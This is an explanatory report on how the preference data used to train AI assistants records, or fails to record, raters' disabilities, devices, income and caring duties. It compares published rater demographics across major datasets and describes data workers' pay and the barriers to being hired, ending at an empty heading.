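# Whose abilities and circumstances are encoded in the preference data that trains AI models

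## What is preference data, and where can a rater's situation enter it?

Preference data is a set of records, each holding a prompt, two or more AI-written answers, and a note of which answer a person judged better. Developers of AI assistants use these records to train and compare models. The people who judge the answers are raters, also called annotators, labelers or data workers in the literature.

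Suppose someone asks an assistant which of four phone contracts is cheapest for a person who makes few calls, and the developer has two candidate answers. One is a table with a row for each contract and nine columns, from the monthly price to the fee for leaving early. The other is four short sentences that give the cheapest contract, its price and its one catch. A rater at a large monitor scans the price column, sees the alternatives side by side, and marks the table as better.

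Another rater is blind and uses a screen reader. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) explains that this program turns the contents of the screen into speech or braille and delivers them in sequence. *What makes web data tables accessible?* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) describes how VoiceOver, the screen reader built into Mac computers, handles a simple table. It speaks the caption and the number of columns and rows. The user then moves from cell to cell and hears each value with its position, plus the column heading when entering a new column: "Doses administered by day, 0, column 2 of 3." A table with four contracts and nine columns has thirty-six such cells. This rater listens to the four sentences once and marks them as better. Both raters have judged honestly, but their records contradict each other and don't include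 the reason.

Blind people can use tables, and proper markup helps. In *Find and Seek* (2019), Williams, Clarke and colleagues gave 21 screen-reader users look-up tasks on web pages with ordinary visual layouts and on pages rewritten with proper table markup. With the markup, participants were faster at combining information from across a page and more accurate at finding items that met several criteria, which is roughly what choosing a phone contract involves. Most of the 13 blind and low-vision people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed moved through tables fluently. They had trouble with merged cells, blank cells, stacked headings, large tables and missing markup. The University of Colorado Boulder's guidance compares a table without headers to a game of Battleship, because the listener moves from cell to cell without knowing where they are. Practice also matters. In *SweeperBot* (2025),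 a study of a tool for exploring 3D models by screen reader, one participant found table navigation very easy with the right shortcuts, while another thought it might be challenging for people with less experience of it.

So with some practice and clean markup, the blind rater might have preferred the table. The rater can't control the markup, which depends on the rating page. A participant in *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) complained that the plain-text view in Copilot, a coding assistant, sometimes includes markup language or presents tables in ways that are hard to interpret. If a rating page did the same, the label would count the page's fault against the answer.

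### From a prompt to a trained assistant

The standard way to train an assistant on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are added because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct example to copy.

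Developers first gather prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests collecting 50,000 to 100,000, some from real use and some synthetic. In other set-ups, the rater supplies the prompt while chatting with the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early Anthropic interface that worked this way.

Models then write several answers to each prompt, four to eight in the *Guide*'s recipe, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Lambert writes that developers prefer to take these answers from the model they are training or a close relative, because each model has its own patterns and the labels work best on those patterns. This restricts what a rater can express, since the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one. If both answers to the phone question are wide tables, a rater who wants plain sentences can only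 pick the less awkward table.

Raters next see the answers together and mark a choice, often on a scale. They can mark a tie on a five-point scale but must favor one answer on an eight-point scale. They work from long instructions, covering corner cases and priorities, that the developer and a data vendor agree on before work begins. The vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Before training, developers commonly keep only which answer a rater preferred, even if the rater also marked how strongly. The resulting data doesn't distinguish a rater who could not get through the table at all from one who mildly disliked its look.

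The ratings are then pooled, and small rules at this step can have large effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a recipe that assigns three raters to each pair and discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. Two out of three is only 67 percent, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If two raters with monitors and one with a screen reader judged the phone answers, the pair would probably be discarded. It is hard to know how many developers apply such a rule, because good collection of preference data is, according to Lambert, among the most opaque parts of the process.

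Developers fit a reward model to the remaining labels, often by taking a language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until it tends to score the answers raters chose higher than the ones they rejected. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) at times models each rater as having a private, unobserved scoring rule. The reward model replaces all those rules with one score, and most of the methods in that survey take only the pairwise choices as input, without any record of whether a rater was looking or listening.

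In the last stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Developers usually repeat this sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them continually updating the data, prompts and reward models, and Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. A habit the assistant picks up in one round therefore shapes the answers raters choose between in the next.

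Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that this works because how much the assistant's probabilities differ from the starting model's can serve as the reward.

Training raters supply labels that change a model, while evaluation raters supply labels that help decide which existing model looks best. Both groups can do the same task, and ordinary users do it too when they pick the answer they prefer from two shown in a chat application.

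Paid people still do both kinds of work. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as tasks for the workers it engages through data platforms. AI models now make some of the comparisons too, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

### Abilities, devices and life situations

A rater's abilities are what their body, mind and skills allow them to do, such as following a nine-column table when it is read aloud. Their devices are the equipment they use to read and answer. On a small phone, perhaps two of the nine columns fit on the screen at once. Their life situation is their money, time and surroundings. A rater without savings may see immediately that a contract with a large upfront payment is useless to them, however low its total cost.

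Users have similar circumstances. A user constraint is a fact about a user's body, skills, device, money, time or surroundings that limits which answers the user can act on. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 blind people who use AI tools for help with computer problems. One user told ChatGPT that they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly steps for sharing an Excel document, but the reply included an instruction to click the green button. Some participants also had to replay long answers several times to find the steps, because they could not skim. Ten of the 14 preferred structured steps to long conversational paragraphs, so plain prose does not suit every user.

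A helpfulness norm is a consistent pattern in what a trained model treats as a good answer, such as its usual length, layout, reading level or assumptions about the reader's resources. Examples would be answering every comparison question with a table, or writing for a reader who has a mouse and can see colours. Such a norm serves only people whose circumstances match its assumptions.

Where a norm comes from is a separate question, as the green button example shows. Instructions like that are common on the web. Kodandaram and colleagues cite Microsoft's official guide to inserting a table in Word, which tells readers to click "Insert" and select "Table", and includes annotated screenshots but no equivalent keyboard shortcuts. A model could have learned this style from such pages before any rater saw its answers. Raters may then have rewarded the style, left it alone, or pushed against it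 without success, and the bad answer alone doesn't show which.

As for the raters, their situations can enter the data, or drop out of it, at five points.

1. In recruitment, a developer or vendor settles who gets the chance to rate at all.
2. The rating interface can shut out a person whom the vendor has hired, or show that person the answers in a form that no user will ever meet.
3. The instructions may tell raters to judge for an imagined typical user, and so to set aside what they themselves could or could not use.
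4. When developers filter and pool the labels, they may discard a minority judgement as noise or let the majority outvote it.
5. The choice of prompts limits which needs can come up, since nobody can rate an answer to a question that nobody put to the model.

A person can therefore be in the rater pool without affecting the model. Counting the raters who have disabilities, or who work on phones, would answer the question about recruitment but not the other four.

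### What a rater believes and what a rater can do

Most research on whether preference data represents people is about their opinions. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build models that serve people with differing values or needs without reducing them to one average. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works in and around this field. They sort the field's answers to "whose preferences?" into whole populations, countries and regions, and social or demographic subgroups. They begin the review by naming differences in political priorities, moral intuitions, cultural expectations and everyday judgements.

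Individual studies use similar categories. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) divides survey respondents by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset from five countries, balances samples of its annotators by age, gender and ethnicity and also reports their education and political orientation. Of these categories, income comes closest to a material limit, but the sycophancy study uses it to group people by how they answer an opinion survey and does not consider whether they could afford to follow a piece of advice.

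Disability does appear in one of Wu and Bodhwani's illustrations, where the model must prioritize access for people with limited mobility when answering whether a city should expand car-free streets. Access is a position in a debate here, and someone who walks without difficulty can hold it as firmly as someone who uses a wheelchair. But a sighted rater who sincerely believes that answers should suit blind readers may still overlook a table's missing header markup, because the table looks normal on the screen. Two blind raters with opposing politics may both lose their place at the same merged cell. Balancing a pool by nationality and politics therefore does not ensure balance in how its members read, what equipment they have, or what they can pay for.

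Some work starts from differences in ability rather than in values. *Sightation Counts* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a collection of diagram descriptions for blind and low-vision users, begins with the observation that annotators and end users often differ in their needs and in what they can see. Recruiting raters with more varied opinions would not close that gap.

A rater's preferences and circumstances are hard to separate in the records. A rater who keeps choosing the shorter answer may like brevity, or they may be listening through a screen reader or hurrying because the job pays a fixed sum per comparison. The label is the same in each case, so a developer would need to know how the rater was working, as well as where they live and how they vote, to tell these cases apart.

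## What do developers and datasets disclose about their raters?

Developers and researchers have published the age, location and education level of some groups of raters. They have published very little about how these raters read, what equipment they used or what they could afford. Anthropic asked raters about disability for a dataset it described in 2022, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported raters' household income the same year. The descriptions of two larger public datasets released since then include neither. None of the four descriptions includes figures on screen readers or other assistive technology.

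### The early surveys

Surveys of raters date back to at least 2020, when OpenAI trained models to summarize text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) justifies the survey by arguing that, where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups it will affect. The survey was optional and anonymous, and OpenAI told labelers that the results would not affect hiring or firing. The twenty-one who replied varied in ethnicity, nationality, age, gender and education, but were more likely to be White and American.

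OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a critical survey of how developers handle values and data, OpenAI chose people who were good at spotting sensitive content and who tended to agree with the researchers about what to flag and how to rank answers. This selection could exclude people who rank answers differently from the researchers because they read them differently.

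Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and later papers disagree about what the figures mean. *Decoding Alignment* reports that 53 percent of the labelers were based in Southeast Asia. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the same survey with four others and lists 22 percent as living in the Philippines and 22 percent in Bangladesh, which is in South Asia. The 53 percent may describe ethnicity rather than location, since Kirk and colleagues count 58 percent of the respondents as Asian.

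*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic survey that asked workers about difficulties with hearing, vision, cognition, mobility and self-care. Of the 28 "select workers", who according to Kirk and colleagues supplied more than 80 percent of the feedback, 25 reported no disability, and there was one report each of difficulty with hearing, vision and mobility. Among 115 general workers, 106 reported no disability and one reported a vision difficulty.

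At least one person with a vision difficulty probably compared answers for one of the best-known preference datasets. Nobody can now find out which answers that person preferred, because Anthropic collected the survey responses anonymously and its researchers could not connect them to anyone's work. The term "vision difficulty" also doesn't indicate whether the person used a screen reader, enlarged the text or did neither. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a related Anthropic paper about workers who tried to provoke harmful output, reports the same disability counts for its 115 respondents, so it and the dataset's paper probably draw on one survey.

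DeepMind set the narrowest eligibility rules of the three. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. Its raters had to be UK residents and native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, and DeepMind used ratings only from those who passed at least 75 percent of the comprehension checks. The company's policy was to pay at least the living wage for a worker's location. The paper's tables include household income, the only direct measure of raters' finances in any of these datasets, though all the raters were graduates. The tables don't include disability or device.

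Kirk and colleagues' comparison of the early studies has rows for gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity and education, and a second table for countries. It has no row for disability, which Anthropic had published, or income, which DeepMind had published, so later readers could easily miss that anyone had asked about them.

A rater pool can include many disabled people. In *STAR* (2024), a study in which US residents tried to provoke harmful output and annotated the resulting conversations, only 45.7 percent of participants reported no disability. Another 12.5 percent were listed under "vision", a label that could cover anything from blindness to a much milder difficulty. The work concerned safety rather than which of two answers is more helpful, but it was more than a small pilot, with participants contributing 3,236 hours in total.

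### How many people, and how much each of them did

Even the size of a rater pool can be hard to determine. For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Kirk and colleagues report 28 participants, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, reports 115 annotators. Each figure matches the number of people who answered a survey. In the red-teaming project, 115 of the 324 workers filled in the questionnaire, so the full pool for the preference data may well have been larger than either figure.

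The figure for Sparrow has a similar problem. Kirk and colleagues list 533 people who gave demographic information, but in Glaese and colleagues' paper, 533 is the number of completed well-being questionnaires. Raters received a questionnaire after each task that exposed them to harmful language, so one person could have completed several.

A headcount can also mislead when a few people do most of the work. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, lists 56 contractors, 10 from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI. The five busiest provided around half the data, and the other 51 averaged about one percent each. In the Anthropic red-teaming project, roughly 50 of about 300 workers made some 80 percent of the attacks. A demographic table counts every respondent once, so a blind rater could be two percent of a pool of 50 but produce far less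 than two percent of the data. None of these early papers breaks down the amount of work by disability.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset partly in response to gaps like these. They linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile so that they would know which person had given it.

They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and paid them £9 an hour. For the UK and the US, they requested samples of 300 people, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 studies, one per country, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from filling the places. Participants completed a survey, then talked with AI models about subjects they chose and rated the answers. They were each asked for six conversations, which kept the number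 of contributions per person much more even than in WebGPT.

PRISM reports 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Of these participants, 104 completed only the survey, leaving 1,396 who took part in conversations. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38, and where they lived is more relevant to their surroundings. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, nine in India and seven in the Philippines, but none was living in any of those countries. Nearly half lived in the US or the UK. PRISM is far more varied than the early datasets in most respects, but it has no residents of the Philippines or Bangladesh, the two countries that accounted for 44 percent of InstructGPT's survey respondents.

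About 59 percent of participants in Kirk and colleagues' dataset had at least a bachelor's degree, and 7 percent were 65 or older. The researchers acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised models that uses the data, gives a similar warning.

The survey's demographic section asked about:

- age and gender
- employment status, marital status and education
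- ethnicity and religion
- English proficiency
- country of birth and country of residence

Disability, income, caring duties and assistive technology are not on the list. Employment status gives a hint about income and caring duties. Of the participants, 7.5 percent were unemployed and looking for work, and 3.1 percent were homemakers or stay-at-home parents. But a parent with a job would count as employed, and an unemployed person may have a well-paid partner. Participants also wrote a short description of their values and what was important to them, but this would reveal a disability only if someone chose to mention it.

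PRISM didn't need to ask participants which device they used, because the consent form told them to use a laptop or desktop computer and warned that the task was "NOT compatible with mobile devices." Anyone who followed that instruction saw the answers on a computer. People whose only device was a phone could not take part, even if they fitted the quotas for age, gender and country.

### Community Alignment

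For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, a data-labeling vendor hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in two waves during 2025. The vendor paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. All raters had to know some English, even those judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in English for the quality auditors.

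The researchers aimed to match the age, gender and education of each country's existing generative AI users, rather than those of its whole population. For ethnicity, they used national figures. Matching current users is reasonable for a company that wants to please them, but it could also preserve existing gaps in who uses AI. If an assistant is awkward to use with a screen reader, few blind people will use it, and a sample that matches its users will include few blind raters.

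The vendor could not meet even these targets because some of the people it invited did not take part, and India's sample ended up 69 percent male. The researchers ran the second wave to bring in groups that the first had missed, then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. They gave up on balancing education, which they found hardest. Between 7 and 17 percent of raters, depending on the country, had no more than secondary schooling.

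Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation tool that they needed help by live video call, and some finished late or not at all. The paper attributes this to a digital divide but doesn't report whether failing eyesight, stiff hands or unfamiliarity with the technology caused the trouble. Its demographic tables don't cover disability or experience with computers. The project also removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality or performance checks. Without more information about them, outsiders can't tell whether they were careless or the tool worked badly for them.

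### Arena sites

Arena-style websites gather preferences from any visitor who types a prompt, sees answers from competing models and votes for one, usually without payment. Developers and journalists use the resulting rankings to compare models, so these visitors act mainly as evaluation raters.

Kirk and colleagues describe the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, as drawing on a narrow community that leans towards coding and similar tasks. They contrast it with another volunteer project, OpenAssistant Conversations, which let contributors supply demographic details if they chose. When they ranked models from Chatbot Arena's votes using the same method as for PRISM, the rankings differed noticeably. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as zephyr-7b, did significantly better. The difference could come from the people, from the topics, since PRISM steered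 participants towards values and controversy, or from payment, since PRISM paid its participants. Without information about who voted in Chatbot Arena, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

The table sets the datasets side by side. "Not reported" means that the published description has no such item.

| Dataset | Raters | Recruitment and screening | Pay | Countries | Education | Age | Disability | Device or assistive technology | Income | Caring duties |
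|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40; 19 surveyed | Upwork, Scale AI; agreement with researchers | surveyed raters called it fair | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 89% with a degree | 74% under 35 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | total unclear; 28 select and 115 general workers surveyed | Upwork, Mechanical Turk | $20 an hour for red-teaming on Upwork | US | 71% of select workers with a degree | 46% of select workers under 35 | asked; "none" for 25 of 28 and 106 of 115 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
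| Sparrow | total unclear | crowdsourcing platform; degree, native English, comprehension checks | at least the living wage | UK | all with a degree | 48% under 35 | not reported | not reported | asked | not reported |
| PRISM | 1,500, of whom 1,396 had conversations | Prolific; fluent English | £9 an hour | 38; US 26%, UK 23% | 59% with a degree | 50% under 35 | not reported | laptop or desktop required | not reported | not reported, apart from 3% homemakers |
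| Community Alignment | 3,603 | vendor; some English, training tasks, attention tests | $28 to $90 an hour | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 74% to 82% finished post-secondary education | 42% to 74% under 35 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | anonymous visitors | open website | none | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

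### Documentation, and what it leaves out

The datasets in the table are public or at least described in some detail, but outsiders know much less about the private preference data that commercial developers also hold. *Decoding Alignment* found that OpenAI had given no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work, so even the limited survey of 19 people had no published successor. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, had already called private companies' decision-making about such data opaque. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might build preference datasets instead. They also noted that companies can cite users' privacy as a reason not to share data, and argued for keeping alignment data separate from commercial data to remove that reason.

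Researchers have proposed standard forms of documentation, including the data statement, a structured account of where a dataset's language came from and who produced and labeled it. Kirk and colleagues wrote one for PRISM, with headings such as language variety, speaker demographics, annotator demographics and speech situation. It is unusually thorough. It reports that the participants were active internet users from a single platform and that two cyberattacks interrupted some people's sessions. But it omits the rule against phones, which is in the consent form, in a separate appendix. The headings cover who the annotators were and the circumstances in which they produced the text, and a researcher can easily complete both fully without considering what device the annotators used.

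Withholding some details about raters can be reasonable. In a group of 28 workers, a colleague may be able to guess which person is listed as having a hearing difficulty. Anthropic's anonymous survey protected people by not linking their answers to their work, but this made the disability figures useless for studying preferences. PRISM kept the link and relied on pseudonyms, an option not to answer, and terms of use that forbid identifying participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains, and it would grow if the profiles also listed impairments and equipment.

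Missing information about raters also limits what anyone can correct later. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to rebalance the rater pool of PRISM, and they note that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed demographic information. They wanted a panel that resembled US adults, so they set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people. They could ensure the right share of married people because PRISM recorded marital status, but they had no comparable way to check whether any of the 145 was blind.

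## Who does the rating work, and who is kept out of it?

Disabled people and people on low incomes do some of this work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and the economy. Thirty-four percent of respondents reported a disability. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 25 percent relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Twenty-two percent had been homeless because they could not afford to move or find affordable housing.

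These figures don't give the share of all US raters who are disabled or poor. The two organizations tested the survey on union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks, which probably reach people with complaints more easily than others. Respondents also had different jobs, including search quality rater, LLM evaluator and content writer, so only some of them compare AI answers. Still, a developer who hires through US vendors may already have a good number of disabled raters without knowing it.

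Workers said in the interviews that remote jobs with flexible hours suit people whose health, disability or caring duties keep them out of ordinary workplaces. One contractor on Google projects went back to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job and having worse long COVID each time. An evaluator in Pennsylvania works at home while her daughter plays and naps, because she can't afford childcare.

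Of 42 respondents, apparently the disabled workers who answered a follow-up question, only three had an accommodation, meaning a change to the work or equipment, such as extra time, that lets a disabled person do the job. Some of the other 39 may not have needed one. But around a fifth of all respondents were independent contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity point out that US disability rights law does not protect contractors the way it protects employees, so a contractor who asks for more time to listen to two long answers depends on the vendor's goodwill.

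*Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) gives a count with less obvious self-selection. In October 2020, Rechkemmer and Yin posted a survey for US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. They advertised it as a survey about the demographics and activities of online workers, so disabled people had no particular reason to choose it. Of the 1,097 responses left after unreliable ones were removed, 181 (16.5 percent) came from people who reported a disability. The paper cites an earlier estimate of about 22 percent for the same platform and 26 percent for US adults in general. Disability becomes more common with age, and the respondents' average age was only 37, which may explain some of the gap with US adults in general.

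The 181 respondents could select more than one condition. Eighty-three chose depression, bad nerves or anxiety, 76 a back or neck problem, and 58 a problem with their arms or hands. Only 25, about 2 percent of everyone surveyed, had difficulty seeing while wearing glasses or contact lenses. A person with back pain may read a nine-column table of phone contracts as easily as anyone, so a total such as 34 or 16.5 percent gives little idea of how many raters would struggle to read such a table.

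Disabled respondents were also much more likely than the others to count their Mechanical Turk earnings as their full-time income; 68 percent did. Yet 47 percent estimated those earnings at $50 to $200 a week, and another 31 percent at $10 to $50. The disabled respondents had generally joined more recently and tended to work fewer hours a day. The same pattern may hold among the people who produce preference data, but the survey predates ChatGPT and covers every kind of small task.

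### Data workers outside the United States

European data workers are often well educated but at a disadvantage in the job market. In WageIndicator's interview *Ghostwork*, Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University describes a short survey that her team posted as a paid task on several platforms, which received more than 5,000 responses. Many respondents were highly educated, and many were migrants or cared for relatives alongside the work. In a later round of 137 interviews, the team met a neuroscientist who had left her university job because a medical condition meant she needed more time to get up in the morning.

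Ter Hoeven divides the survey respondents by motive. About 73 percent worked temporarily or occasionally, including older people who treated the tasks as a pastime. Another 10 percent were recent arrivals who tended to be older and have above-average household incomes, and 8 percent were supplementing another income. The remaining 8 percent relied on data work as their main income and suffered most from the poor conditions.

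*Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* describes a smaller survey, of 577 people in nine European countries in 2023 and 2024. Their median age was 27, 64 percent had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 21 percent were born outside the country where they lived. Three-quarters earned less than 50 euros a month from the work. That figure excludes their other income, so someone who earned 25 euros from small tasks may have had a good salary or no other income. A developer who knew only what it paid its raters would not know which of them could afford to follow the advice they were judging.

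In Kenya the work is more often a main job. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 57 responses to a survey run with the country's Data Labelers Association. Respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. They had earned around $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer, and the self-employed paid for their own electricity and internet. None of the women and only two in ten men earned enough to cover a data worker's living and working costs, as calculated by WageIndicator. The sample is small, and workers feared for their jobs at the time of the survey, after Meta had ended a contract with the Nairobi company Sama and more than 1,000 people had lost their work.

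Elsewhere the evidence is even thinner. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, cites 2025 reporting that Scale AI's workers in the Philippines, who labeled data for Google's self-driving car division, received less than the legal minimum wage and no health insurance or paid leave. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators from Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. Of the respondents, 68.8 percent were women, 71.4 percent had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The first two percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 30, so some respondents probably skipped questions.

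Mushro also describes María, a 34-year-old mother in Caracas, who logs in at 4 a.m. because the day's tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. She checks for new ones during breaks from caring for her child and her elderly mother. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data-labeling company, and acknowledges that the survey over-represents people with reliable internet and electricity. People who lose power for hours a day are the hardest to hire and survey, though they would know better than most what an assistant should offer a user with a failing connection.

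Mushro cites earlier research in India in which many women annotators often had to hand their earnings to their husbands. Their wages are therefore a poor guide to what they could spend. Mushro adds that Indian annotators have some access to maternity benefits, pensions and housing subsidies, and have better internet than workers in Venezuela.

A developer could therefore have many raters who worry about money but few who find reading difficult or have never owned a computer. The low-paid workers in the European and Kenyan surveys are mostly young graduates. They may notice that a phone contract has a large upfront payment, but they are unlikely to have trouble understanding "early termination fee".

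### The turn to highly paid experts

In 2025 and 2026, better-paid work emerged alongside the small tasks. AI companies now hire professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade answers. Comparing two answers produces one label, while a rubric can grade every answer a model writes to a prompt. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the head of the recruitment company Mercor discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text, and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

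Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take these jobs as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. It reports that rates can reach $150 an hour or more, but that companies treat even these workers as expendable. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Advertised rates don't account for unpaid waiting or the weeks between projects, so actual earnings may be considerably lower.

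Even jobs without a specialist subject can have strict entry requirements. Mercor's current listing for *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* pays $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants must be current or recent master's students, or have a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. They must also own a Mac with a recent operating system.

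Graduates are common at every level of pay, so a degree alone does not distinguish the experts from everyone else. The listing specifies a particular kind of university, and other projects specify a profession. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, which surveyed 3,830 people who provide services online in 15 countries, found a mostly male, highly educated workforce of prime working age. Most sold skilled professional services rather than doing small tasks. The survey covers all kinds of online work, but the workers it describes are similar to those the expert projects look for. A woman who left school at 16 to care for a parent would meet few of these projects' requirements, even if she could judge advice about caring for a parent well.

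The difference in income is large, though hourly pay can mislead here too. A laid-off lawyer on $100 an hour may have debts and no other work, while the Candy Crush-like tasks that ter Hoeven describes attract some people who don't need the money. The expert tier probably includes people who have recently become poorer, but it is less likely to include anyone who has been poor for a long time, because it requires a long career or a prestigious degree.

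People differ in how much free time they have and in how it is broken up. A parent may be able to fit a five-minute task into a child's nap, but not a two-hour one. Mercor's generalists commit to roughly 10 to 20 hours a week on their own schedule, which suits a graduate student or someone with a day job. In the union survey, 66 percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for such time. Kenyan respondents who used several platforms worked well beyond an average week of 45 hours. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating video and then started a second job writing messages behind AI sex bots.

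### Getting hired

None of these surveys include people who never get into the workforce, and some obstacles come before the first task. If the blind rater from the phone-contract example tries to sign up on a platform, the registration page may include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated programs, often by asking visitors to recognize distorted letters or pick out pictures.

Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork?*, interviewed 17 disabled crowdworkers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults, about 12 percent of whom had done crowdwork. One barrier they found was CAPTCHAs that disabled people could not use when they tried to create an account. Platforms may have since replaced some of these CAPTCHAs. Where one remains, a person who gives up at that page does not appear in a dataset's demographic table, and the developer has no reason to suspect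 a problem.

Only 18 percent of the openings on AITraining.jobs accept applicants from anywhere in the world. The requirement for a Mac shuts out people who can't afford one. A blind applicant who has spent years learning a Windows screen reader would also have to switch to VoiceOver, the Mac's screen reader, and learn its commands before they could work quickly.

Many vendors then require a qualification test. In the union survey, 53 percent of respondents said they received no pay for testing, and one worker described passing a test and then getting no work. Mercor, by contrast, promises a short paid assessment in its listing. Where a test is unpaid, an applicant who needs twice as long to read it spends twice as much time for the same chance of work. Someone with savings can take that risk more easily than someone who needs to earn money immediately.

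An AI system may also interview the applicant. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, describes a 20-minute video interview that every Mercor candidate takes with an AI voice agent. The agent assesses expertise, reasoning and clarity of communication, and candidates can retake the interview up to three times. The generalist listing mentions a three-minute conversation. A deaf applicant, or one whose speech the software does not recognize well, could fail either version for reasons unrelated to how well they judge written answers.

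Researchers have studied similar tests in ordinary hiring. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked disabled people to complete personality tests, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview (CDT 2024). The participants included people with low vision, brain injuries, autism and hearing loss. In *Disqualified by Disability*, 17 disabled participants took up to eight simulated assessments on commercial practice sites, where the researchers found accessibility failures. The participants were hourly workers, lawyers and law students, and none of the tests was for rating work. These studies therefore don't show how often AI interviews reject disabled raters, but they give developers good reason to check.

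Mercor's listing offers reasonable accommodations on request. An applicant who asks has to disclose a disability, or at least hint at one, before knowing whether the company will hire them, so some will prefer to struggle through the standard interview.

Monitoring can continue after hiring. More than 40 percent of the online workers Eurofound surveyed faced intrusive controls that combine surveillance with other restrictions. According to Humait's *Mercor review* (2026), a blog post on a job board, some Mercor contracts require a program called Insightful, which can log activity and take screenshots. A rater who rests often because of pain, or who listens for ten minutes without touching the keyboard, could look idle in the log. A carer who uses the family computer may not want a program on it that takes screenshots.

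### The time limit

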